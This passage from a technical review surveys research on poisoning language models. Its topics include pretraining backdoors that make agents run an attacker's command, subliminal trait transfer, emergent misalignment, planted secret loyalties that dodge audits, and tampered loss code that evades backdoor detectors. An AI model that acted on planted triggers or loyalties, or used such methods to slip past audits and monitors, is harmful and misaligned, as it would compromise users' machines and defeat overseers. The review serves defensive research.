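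The two studies differ more on what clean training does afterwards. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining without poison, their language-switching backdoor faded slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In their fine-tuning tests, a long run of clean examples after the poison brought attack success close to zero. Zhang and colleagues spread their poison throughout pretraining, so the models were still seeing poisoned examples near the end. They also couldn't reliably measure most of the behaviours before the models had been trained to chat. Their results show that a behaviour was present after post-training, but not how much of it post-training had removed.

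### A backdoor that reaches a finished agent

A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command is more serious than one that produces gibberish, because it can give the attacker control of the user's machine. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu and colleagues followed such a backdoor from pretraining to a working command-line agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% poison, and repeated each combination with three random seeds. All later training used clean data: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 200 command-line tasks.

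The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a string that rarely occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read. The other was a family of ordinary-looking file paths that could already exist on the victim's machine, so the attacker doesn't have to add them.

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one try contained the malicious command. They argue that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This measure makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single try, so the table also gives the share of individual tries that succeeded. All figures are averages over the three seeds, measured at the end of the whole pipeline.

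| Parameters | Form of the poison | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | States the rule | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | States the rule | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | States the rule | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Demonstrates it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
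| 1.7 billion | Demonstrates it | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | Demonstrates it | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The best attack worked about half the time on a single try. With the rare trigger, a single try succeeded less than 2% of the time, even in the largest model. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, 32 independent tries would succeed at least once on 44% of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%. The successes must cluster on certain prompts, and the prompts that worked at all did so on about one try in six. An attacker therefore gains more from trying many different prompts than from repeating the same one.

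Results also varied a lot between seeds. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the three runs ended between 24% and 84% on the 32-try measure. For the largest model, they ended between 88% and 97%.

The ordinary trigger's large advantage partly reflects the test prompts. Its prompts asked for set-up work, in which downloading and running a script can be a normal step, so the planted command fitted them much better than it fitted the rare-trigger prompts. Those were unrelated tasks such as searching files, and Hu and colleagues had removed any that asked for a download or installation. But unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command on either set, so the poison must have caused it. The trigger also worked on paths that appeared nowhere in the poison, with 92.0% success after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents.

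Clean training at first made the backdoor succeed more often. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, success on the 32-try measure averaged 30% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning taught the model the format in which the agent receives requests and issues commands, which it hadn't learned in pretraining.

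The flat line afterwards is weaker evidence of durability than it may seem. Judging by the published settings, preference training lasted about 220 steps at a very low learning rate, and reinforcement learning used about 60 batches of prompts. Commercial developers do far more of both. The clean data also included nothing that would train the models to avoid the command.

An ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After post-training, poisoned models of all sizes produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries when the test tasks didn't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should also check an agent's actions before they run. Developers can do this without knowing the trigger, for example by confining the agent to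 a sandbox or asking a person to confirm risky commands.

### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The table compares two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations are invented conversations in which the trigger appears and the assistant responds with the command, much like the poison of Zhang and colleagues. Stated rules are prose that asserts the connection between trigger and command as a fact, without showing a conversation. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, stated rules reached 92.7% and demonstrations 3.2%. Stated rules are also harder to filter out, because they have no chat format to search for.

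Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations overwrite, while a stated rule becomes something like a belief. Clean post-training teaches the agent how to use its tools but doesn't correct the belief, which the agent still draws on when choosing a command. Earlier work makes this plausible. *Tell, don't show* (2023) trained models on factual statements that conflicted with examples in the same training set, and found that the statements still shifted the models' predictions. Word overlap between prompt and statement couldn't explain the effect.

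Whether clean training overwrites demonstrations remains untested, however, because models trained on demonstrations showed almost no sign of the backdoor at any stage, including directly after pretraining. They may have learned the behaviour only for the chat formats in the poison and not for the agent's own format, in which case later training had nothing to erase. The comparison between stated rules and demonstrations is also confounded, because the rules appeared in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in 20.

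A backdoor planted with demonstrations alone can survive later clean training, as the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues did. Random characters are the same in any chat format, but an agent's command has to appear in the right place and form, which may explain why the form of the poison mattered so much more for the agent.

### Fewer poisoned documents

At 0.1%, the poison in the agent study amounted to roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each, a huge number for an outsider to place. Hu and colleagues therefore tried smaller amounts of the stated-rule poison, with one seed per setting. This table gives a selection of their results at the end of the pipeline:

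| Parameters | Corpus, in tokens | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share of tokens | 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
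| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Ordinary | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

In the largest model, reducing the poison to a tenth of the full rate cut the attack's success from 20.0% to 0.8%. The 20.0% overstates typical success, because it comes from the best of three seeds, which averaged 10.5% at the full rate. With even less poison, success rose from 0.8% to 1.4%, or about six more prompts in a thousand, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. Still, 2,500 documents had some effect, since the same tasks produced no hits without the trigger.

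Souly and colleagues found 250 documents enough to produce gibberish, but with the same number, Hu and colleagues never got the malicious command in any of the five combinations of model size and trigger they tried. Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter, so it is fairer to compare tokens. Their larger set of 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. About that many tokens reliably made a pretrained model produce gibberish, but made a finished agent produce the malicious command in only 0.07% of tries.

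It is unclear whether a larger fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. The same 50,000 documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three model sizes, each trained on a corpus scaled to its size. The smallest model had the highest poisoned share and the weakest backdoor, so poisoned share doesn't explain the order either. With one seed per setting and large differences between seeds, these runs can't separate the effects of document count, poisoned share and model size.

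### Clean training that opposes or rewards the behaviour

Preference training hardly affected the agent's backdoor, but in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* it deactivated a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. After clean DPO, a reward model scored the poisoned model's answers about the same with and without the trigger. The two results probably differ because preference training for safety teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the second backdoor but has little to do with commands in a terminal.

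Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used clean training to target their backdoor, which switches a model's answers from English to German. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the backdoor, and attack success was below 30% after 100 examples. The examples did not need to contain the trigger, so defenders may be able to weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger if they can guess what the backdoor does.

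A developer can also train a fresh model on the old model's answers to clean inputs, which is called distillation. The new model starts without the backdoor and could learn it only from those answers. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) points out that a conventional trigger almost never appears in such inputs, so a high attack success rate in the old model doesn't mean the backdoor will pass to the new one.

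Clean training can strengthen a backdoor when the planted behaviour earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach agents to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. They left the reinforcement learning tasks, reward and training code unchanged. The tool gave correct answers, so agents that consulted it during reinforcement learning earned more reward than those that worked alone. This attacker has more power than one who only supplies data in advance, because the tool keeps providing answers during the later stage. After the poisoned fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, so a developer who tested the model only at that point would have found almost nothing. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded 40% to 98% of the time on inputs like those in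 training and 13% to 30% of the time on held-out ones.

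## Teaching behaviour that no poisoned example shows

An attacker can teach a model behaviour that none of the poisoned examples shows. Geiping and colleagues did this with correctly labelled photographs that didn't include the target image. Researchers have since found several ways to do it with language models. They can optimise text so that training on it changes the weights much as a missing example would, train the model on text that is unrelated to a trait but was generated by a model that has it, or use narrow examples from which the model learns something much broader. So far, these methods usually give an attacker less control than an ordinary backdoor.

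### A secret that the corpus doesn't contain

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) adapted gradient matching to pretraining text. They wanted to make a model complete a secret prompt of 256 random tokens with a secret response of one, five or ten random tokens, without putting the secret into the corpus. As with images, the combined gradient of the poisoned passages has to point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the missing example, here the secret response. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so Bouaziz and colleagues worked with probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position, adjusted those by gradient descent, and drew the final tokens from them.

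The researchers used a cleanly trained model to make 64 passages of 256 tokens for each secret, and scattered copies through the corpus. They then trained new models from different starting weights. In most runs the poison made up 0.003% of tokens, or about 150,000 in a corpus of 5 billion. With five-token responses, the right token was among the model's 20 most likely predictions 20% of the time for a model with 135 million parameters, 80% for one with 360 million and 100% for one with 1.4 billion. Training on another billion clean tokens did not change these figures, and benchmark scores barely differed from those of unpoisoned models.

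For an attacker these are modest results, because a token in the top 20 isn't necessarily the one the model writes. But Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method for tracing datasets, where a few correct tokens are enough. The owner of a dataset adds the poison before publishing it, and later gives the secret prompt to a suspect model. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens and the response is random, so a model that never trained on the dataset has a chance of $q=20/49{,}136$, about 1 in 2,500, of ranking a given response token in its top 20. For $m$ response tokens, the probability of at least $t$ hits by luck is

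$$\sum_{j=t}^{m}\binom{m}{j}\,q^{\,j}(1-q)^{m-j}.$$

With four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of getting five or more hits out of 20 by chance is about 2 in 10 trillion. Five hits would be strong evidence that the developer used the dataset, but an attacker would get a response that was at least three-quarters wrong. For the largest model, the test's probability was about $10^{-55}$. With a simpler poison, which paired single tokens from the prompt with single tokens from the response, the probability fell only to 0.0016.

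The sample of poison in the paper's appendix contains short runs of tokens from the end of the secret sequence, though never the full response, so the secret is not quite as absent as the paper's summary suggests. The model may partly be assembling the response from these pieces.

As with ordinary backdoors, the amount of poison mattered more than its share of the corpus. When Bouaziz and colleagues kept the number of poisoned tokens fixed and enlarged the corpus from 5 to 20 billion tokens, top-20 accuracy fell only from 25% to 20%. The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact model. Poison made with the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on the smallest model than poison made with a model of that same size. But the poisoned passages read as nonsense, and a standard quality filter marked all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues planted only harmless responses and left less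 conspicuous poison to future work.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then trained a "student" model on the lists. The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction, and after training it often named the teacher's animal as its favourite.

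*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per dataset. With wolves as the animal, the share of answers mentioning them rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model. The result depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. A student trained under another company's standard prompt mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's own.

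Cloud and colleagues' explanation concerns a single small training step. Suppose that teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and that the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$. On some unrelated input $x$, the teacher's output changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the slopes of the output with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. If the student learns to match the teacher's output under a squared-error loss, its first step at learning rate $\eta$ is

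$$\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big\langle\Delta,\;\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta\big\rangle=\eta\,|J\Delta|^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is, and moves towards it whenever the trait affects the output for $x$. If $\Delta$ was a gradient step towards the trait, the student's step also lowers the trait's loss or leaves it unchanged.

A model with two weights illustrates why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Both weights begin at 0, the model's answer to number prompts is $w_1+w_2$, and the strength of the trait is $w_2$. The teacher raises $w_2$ to 1, so its number answer becomes 1. A student that learns to answer 1 by gradient descent ends at $w_1=w_2=0.5$ and has half the trait, though it trained only on the number. If the student's number answer is instead $w_1-w_2$, the same training ends at $w_1=0.5$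 and $w_2=-0.5$, so the trait moves in the opposite direction. In a large network, different starting weights can similarly change how the answer responds to each weight.

The argument covers one small step and leaves open how strong the inherited trait will be. It also assumes a change in the teacher's weights, but the teacher in the number experiments usually has only a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) addresses this gap by proposing that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to produce that vector itself.

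*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether a shared start is strictly necessary. The experiments used small open models that differ in known ways, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

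| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
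| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can occur without a shared start, but it is then usually small. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker in pretraining, where the developer begins from random weights that no outsider knows. It is a smaller obstacle in fine-tuning, which often starts from a public model.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, although on a much smaller model. They also replaced each number in the teacher's lists with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. After this change, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models,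 but only 5% to 36% remained in the OLMo models.

A signal of this kind exists only in the dataset as a whole. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, applied the same principle to visible features in image generators. Suppose half the people in a set of portraits smile and half wear glasses, with no connection between the two. The attacker alters pictures until 70% of the people with glasses smile and 30% of the others do. Smiles and glasses are each as common as before, and every picture looks normal, but a generator trained on the set reproduces the new association.

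Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report that attitudes towards a person, country or religion can pass between quite different models through ordinary text, even after strong filtering of the data. It is unclear whether this is the same phenomenon as subliminal learning. Results in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) fit the view that faint traces of meaning in the text carry the attitude, while *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the signal in number lists as close to noise that only a similar network can pick up. Skills can also pass between models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model got better at counting letters after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to general instructions.

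### Broad lessons from narrow examples

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though the training data contained only code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations.

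In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that mixing clean data with the bad examples, as most poisoning attacks would, confined the misbehaviour to prompts that resembled the poison. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure code and helpful conversations, then asked each model eight open-ended questions 100 times. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% and 2.1% of the time, respectively. But when a system prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, the rates under that prompt were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

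Training on the same insecure code causes less misalignment if users in the training examples ask for it. After training on a control dataset in which users explicitly requested insecure code for teaching, GPT-4.1 showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When Dubiński and colleagues phrased the questions as teaching requests, GPT-4.1's misalignment rate was 7.1%, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

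Even harmless examples can teach a model misaligned behaviour. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) wrote 90 questions and answers about personal matters such as a favourite composer. Each answer was innocuous, but together they matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this dataset, which also held 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally.

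Innocuous examples can still be easy to find for someone who knows what to look for. When Draganov and colleagues described this attack to a language model and asked it to check the data, the model flagged all the biographical examples and almost nothing else.

Researchers don't yet know why models generalise so broadly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) groups the proposed explanations into a hidden "misaligned persona" that fine-tuning strengthens, the intentions that the data implies, and properties of the training process. It also cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that the usual test can't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Small differences between published rates therefore mean little.

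### Five tests of control

Planted behaviour is most useful to an attacker if it is strong, appears only when triggered, takes the exact form the attacker wanted, carries over to new situations, and can be predicted before the victim trains the model.

These attacks vary most in strength. Ordinary backdoors often succeed more than 90% of the time, and subliminal learning can match that when the prompts in training and use are identical, but the Hitler persona appeared in less than a third of answers. Adding poison doesn't always strengthen the effect. On some of Dubiński and colleagues' questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined. Draganov and colleagues found that strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000. An outsider who can't limit the amount of clean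 data would find it much harder to reach a given share than a fixed number.

Keeping the behaviour from appearing without the trigger is easier, and clean data helps, as it did in *Homeopathic Learning* and later when Dubiński and colleagues mixed helpful conversations with the insecure code. The secret responses in *Winter Soldier* appeared only after the secret prompt, and the Hitler persona appeared only with the special format. But the attacker may not be able to choose exactly what triggers the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on the Hitler data under a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, a technique that developers use to stop such behaviour from spreading. The persona then almost vanished from conversations without a system prompt. It returned nearly every time under the training prompt, and often under prompts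 that shared only a few words with it, including one that forbade unexpected characters.

Optimised text gives the attacker the most control over the exact form of the behaviour, because the attacker chooses every token of the response. Training on insecure code gives the least control, since the model sometimes gives bad medical advice and sometimes praises dictators, and the attacker has little say over which. The damage is also uneven. After 10,000 clean examples, one of Dubiński and colleagues' models still misbehaved in the code-like format, but mostly on two of the eight questions.

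Broad generalisation is alarming because it carries over better to new situations, but it depends on how the victim trains the model. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), bad behaviour learned in one role spread more widely if researchers had first trained the model to respond in that role much as it does by default. An attacker who poisons data for one unusual context may therefore change the model's behaviour only in that context.

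Whether an attacker can predict the result has become a research question of its own. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured the same behaviour in others. If $p$ is the rate in the training subject and $p'$ the rate in another subject, they found that approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(p')=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

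where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. With $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=0.6$, for instance, raising the first rate from 50% to 90% would raise the second from 16% to 41%. Each pair of subjects has its own line, but different models fall on roughly the same one. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a model out and predicted its results from the others, the median $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers.

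An attacker could measure such a line on open models and apply it to a closed one. But the line only relates the rate of unsafe behaviour in the training subject to the rate in other subjects. How far along it the victim's model ends up depends on settings the victim chooses, such as the learning rate and the length of training. The victim can also change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last few layers of a model, unsafe behaviour spread less for the same rate in the training subject.

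Other clues are weaker. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activations before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers. For subliminal learning, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found a correlation of 0.752 between how well a trait transfers and how easily researchers can induce it by adding a vector to the activations. Tang and colleagues saw a similar link, but could no longer detect it after accounting for the strength of the teacher's preference. In *Phantom Transfer*, applying the same procedure to 30 public figures produced large shifts for some and little change for others. Figures that the model already favoured tended to gain more, but this pattern was noisy in the largest model.

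These results show that training can have surprising side effects, but not that an attacker can choose them. A researcher who trains a model on insecure code and finds that it admires dictators started with a dataset and observed the behaviour. An attacker has to start with a behaviour and find a dataset that produces it through $M$, a training procedure the attacker can't see. The fact that some datasets produce unexpected behaviours doesn't mean that a dataset exists for every behaviour, or that anyone could find it. Published cases are also the ones that worked. However, an attacker who only wants to cause harm may be content with an unpredictable model, and one who can experiment on the same public model that the victim will fine-tune can keep whatever happens to work.

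### Attempts to plant loyalties and goals

A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to advance one person's or organisation's interests in whatever way the situation allows. It is much harder to specify than a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tried to plant a limited version through fine-tuning. They wanted the models to encourage extreme and harmful acts when the user already held extreme views and the acts would benefit one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise.

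This method shows the behaviour openly in the poison, unlike the methods above. The training set had 60,237 invented conversations. Some displayed the loyalty, and others were near misses in which the model refused, either because the user wasn't extreme or because a different politician would benefit. The test used new conversations from a different generator. The models in the last three rows were trained with much more ordinary conversation mixed in.

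| Model | Loyalty appears when it should | Absent when the user isn't extreme | Absent for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, no near misses in training | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |
| 7 billion, 12.5% poison | 61.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 billion, 6.25% poison | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
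| 7 billion, 3.125% poison | 55.5% | 100% | 100% |

By the standards of the five tests, this is fairly strong and very selective. Much of the selectivity comes from the near misses, since the model extended its loyalty to similar politicians without them. Diluting the poison had little effect, but Lamerton and Roger had the model see poisoned examples about 48,000 times in each of these runs, so the runs don't show how few would be enough. For comparison, they planted an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply, in the 7-billion-parameter model. It worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the loyalty behaviour.

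The attack isn't strictly data-only, because Lamerton and Roger added a term to the loss that kept the model close to its original behaviour in ordinary conversations, which an outsider couldn't do. The loyalty also carried over poorly to freer conversations with an automated tester. Even when the tester knew both the politician and the condition, each of the three main models showed the behaviour in only 40% to 50% of 20 conversations. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, more than its trained counterpart, so some of those successes may not have come from the training. The models trained on diluted poison showed the loyalty in 3 of 60 such conversations.

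Data alone has taught models simpler conditional behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* got an agent to act on a rule that its training data only described, and Draganov and colleagues made a model's favourable attitude towards a religion depend on whether the prompt mentioned a particular politician. Their results also show that an attacker's choices are limited. Mentioning the politician's country also made the attitude more favourable, though less so, and the attack worked much worse when they swapped the roles of politician and religion.

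Nothing comparable exists for a model that pursues an attacker's goal on its own initiative across many situations. In *AI Integrity*, a report on securing government AI, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider trigger-phrase backdoors already feasible but say it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could instil a sophisticated loyalty. They thought the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for anyone, but that this might soon change. More capable models would remove that obstacle, but the attacker would still have to write examples that teach a model the intended goal rather than one of the many others that fit the same data.

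## What attackers gain by changing the loss, data order or architecture

An attacker who controls the loss code can add a term that rewards the planted behaviour. In its simplest form, this attack gives the victim the same objective as poisoned data. Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the average loss on clean examples and $L_{\text{bd}}$ the average loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's labels. If the attacker gives the backdoor term a weight $w$, the victim minimises

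$$L_{\text{clean}}+w\,L_{\text{bd}}=(1+w)\left(\frac{1}{1+w}\,L_{\text{clean}}+\frac{w}{1+w}\,L_{\text{bd}}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the average loss over a training set in which a share $w/(1+w)$ of the examples is poison. The factor $1+w$ doesn't change which model parameters minimise the loss, so $w = 0.1$ matches a poisoning rate of $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1% of examples, and $w = 1$ matches 50%.

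The two training runs still differ slightly. The factor $1+w$ lengthens every step of plain gradient descent, by 10% when $w$ is 0.1, although Adam largely cancels this. If the victim also penalises large weights, that penalty becomes weaker by the same factor relative to the rest of the loss. The loss term acts in every batch, whereas at a poisoning rate of 1%, about 72% of random batches of 32 contain no poison. These differences don't let the loss attacker teach the model anything that poisoned data could not. But the loss attacker can more easily give the poison a large influence, because changing $w$ from 0.01 to 1 takes one edit, while few outsiders could supply half of a training set.

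The same algebra applies when a model's builder attacks its users. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studies a builder who wants a model to speak well or badly of a chosen topic. In the paper's supervised fine-tuning attack, the builder minimises the average loss on poisoned examples plus $v$ times the average loss on clean ones. This weighting matches a poisoning rate of $1/(1+v)$, so the attack has a data-only equivalent even though the builder controls the whole training procedure. The builder can also use as much poison as needed and doesn't have to hide it from a data curator.

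Even so, the builder couldn't plant every bias equally well. In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues found that backdoors triggered by particular words or by a topic worked and largely preserved the model's general ability. Topic triggers were usually better at producing negative bias, but neither kind was good at producing positive bias. The two defences in the study could weaken the backdoors, but they either substantially reduced the model's ability or required a lot of extra computation.

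### What a loss can contain and a dataset cannot

A loss can refer directly to the model's weights. Suppose the attacker adds $c\,|\theta-\theta^*|^2$, where $\theta^*$ is a set of target weights, and let $g$ be the clean gradient where training comes to rest. The total gradient there is zero, so

$$g+2c(\theta-\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{and}\qquad|\theta-\theta^*|=\frac{|g|}{2c}.$$

If the clean gradient has limited length, a large enough $c$ brings the resting point as close to the target as the attacker likes, without any poisoned examples. With poisoning alone, reaching Lu and colleagues' target for logistic regression on MNIST required poisoned data equal to at least 115% of the clean set. But the attacker's code would have to contain or download all the target weights, which would be conspicuous for a large model.

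In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov developed a more practical attack. Their attacker changes the loss code and afterwards sees neither the training data nor the finished model. For each batch, the code makes triggered copies of the victim's own examples and returns the loss

$$\alpha_0L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha_1L_{\text{bd}}+\alpha_2L_{\text{ev}}.$$

The optional last term penalises signs that a backdoor detector would look for. The three coefficients add up to 1, and the code recalculates them during training to make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. For example, if the clean and backdoor gradients are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2, the coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2. A small step then lowers both losses at the same rate, so neither task dominates. A fixed dataset can't adjust the balance this way, because the expected share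 of poison is the same in every batch. An attacker who supplies new data at each step could come close by varying the amount of poison.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the attacker's gain on a network that reads two-digit numbers. One trigger makes the network output the sum of the digits, and another makes it output their product.

| Coefficients of the three losses | Numbers read correctly | Correct products with trigger | Correct sums with trigger |
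|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| One third each | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| Recalculated during training | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

Giving each loss a third of the weight is equivalent to a training set that is two-thirds poison. Recalculating the coefficients improved on this by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points and beat every fixed share of poisoned inputs in the experiment. The gain is small given that the attack requires considerably more access, but it matters more to an attacker who can't see the training run and so can't tune the coefficients by hand.

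Because the attack makes its poison from each training batch, it also works on private data that an outsider could never alter. On ImageNet, it made the model assign 99% of triggered images to the chosen class and left clean accuracy at 65.3%. An attacker could probably teach a model the same rule with ordinary triggered copies prepared in advance, if the victim accepted them. Fixed data is not enough when the right poison depends on the model's current weights.

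Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used poisoned loss code to fool Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for an unusually small patch that makes a model assign any image to one class. Their code runs the same search during training and trains the model to resist the patches it finds. The smallest patch Neural Cleanse then found was larger than for a model without a backdoor. To fool a second detector, which checks which parts of an image most influence the model's prediction, they added a penalty on the network's internal activations, which labels can't express directly. The two evasions lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 and 0.3 points.

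They also compared their loss attack with data poisoning when the victim clips gradients and adds noise. The loss attack still succeeded 99% of the time under settings strong enough to stop an attack with 1% poisoned data. But it added its backdoor term to every batch, so the derivation above suggests that a fair comparison would use a much higher poisoning rate.

Retraining on clean data doesn't help a victim who keeps the malicious code, because the code plants the backdoor again. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph, the record of operations that produced each loss value, against a signed copy at every training step. The attack's extra loss terms need extra passes through the network, which change the graph.

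Tampered model code can also make a model memorise secrets in the victim's data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes code that searches private fine-tuning data for secrets during training, so that the attacker can later extract them from the model. According to the paper, tampered weights work poorly for this because ordinary gradient descent does not reliably memorise random strings that appear rarely.

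### Reordering clean data

The order of the data matters because each gradient depends on the steps before it. Suppose the victim trains on one batch and then another. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients at the starting weights, $H_1$ and $H_2$ the curvatures of their losses, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The two steps together change the weights by approximately

$$-\eta(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2g_1.$$

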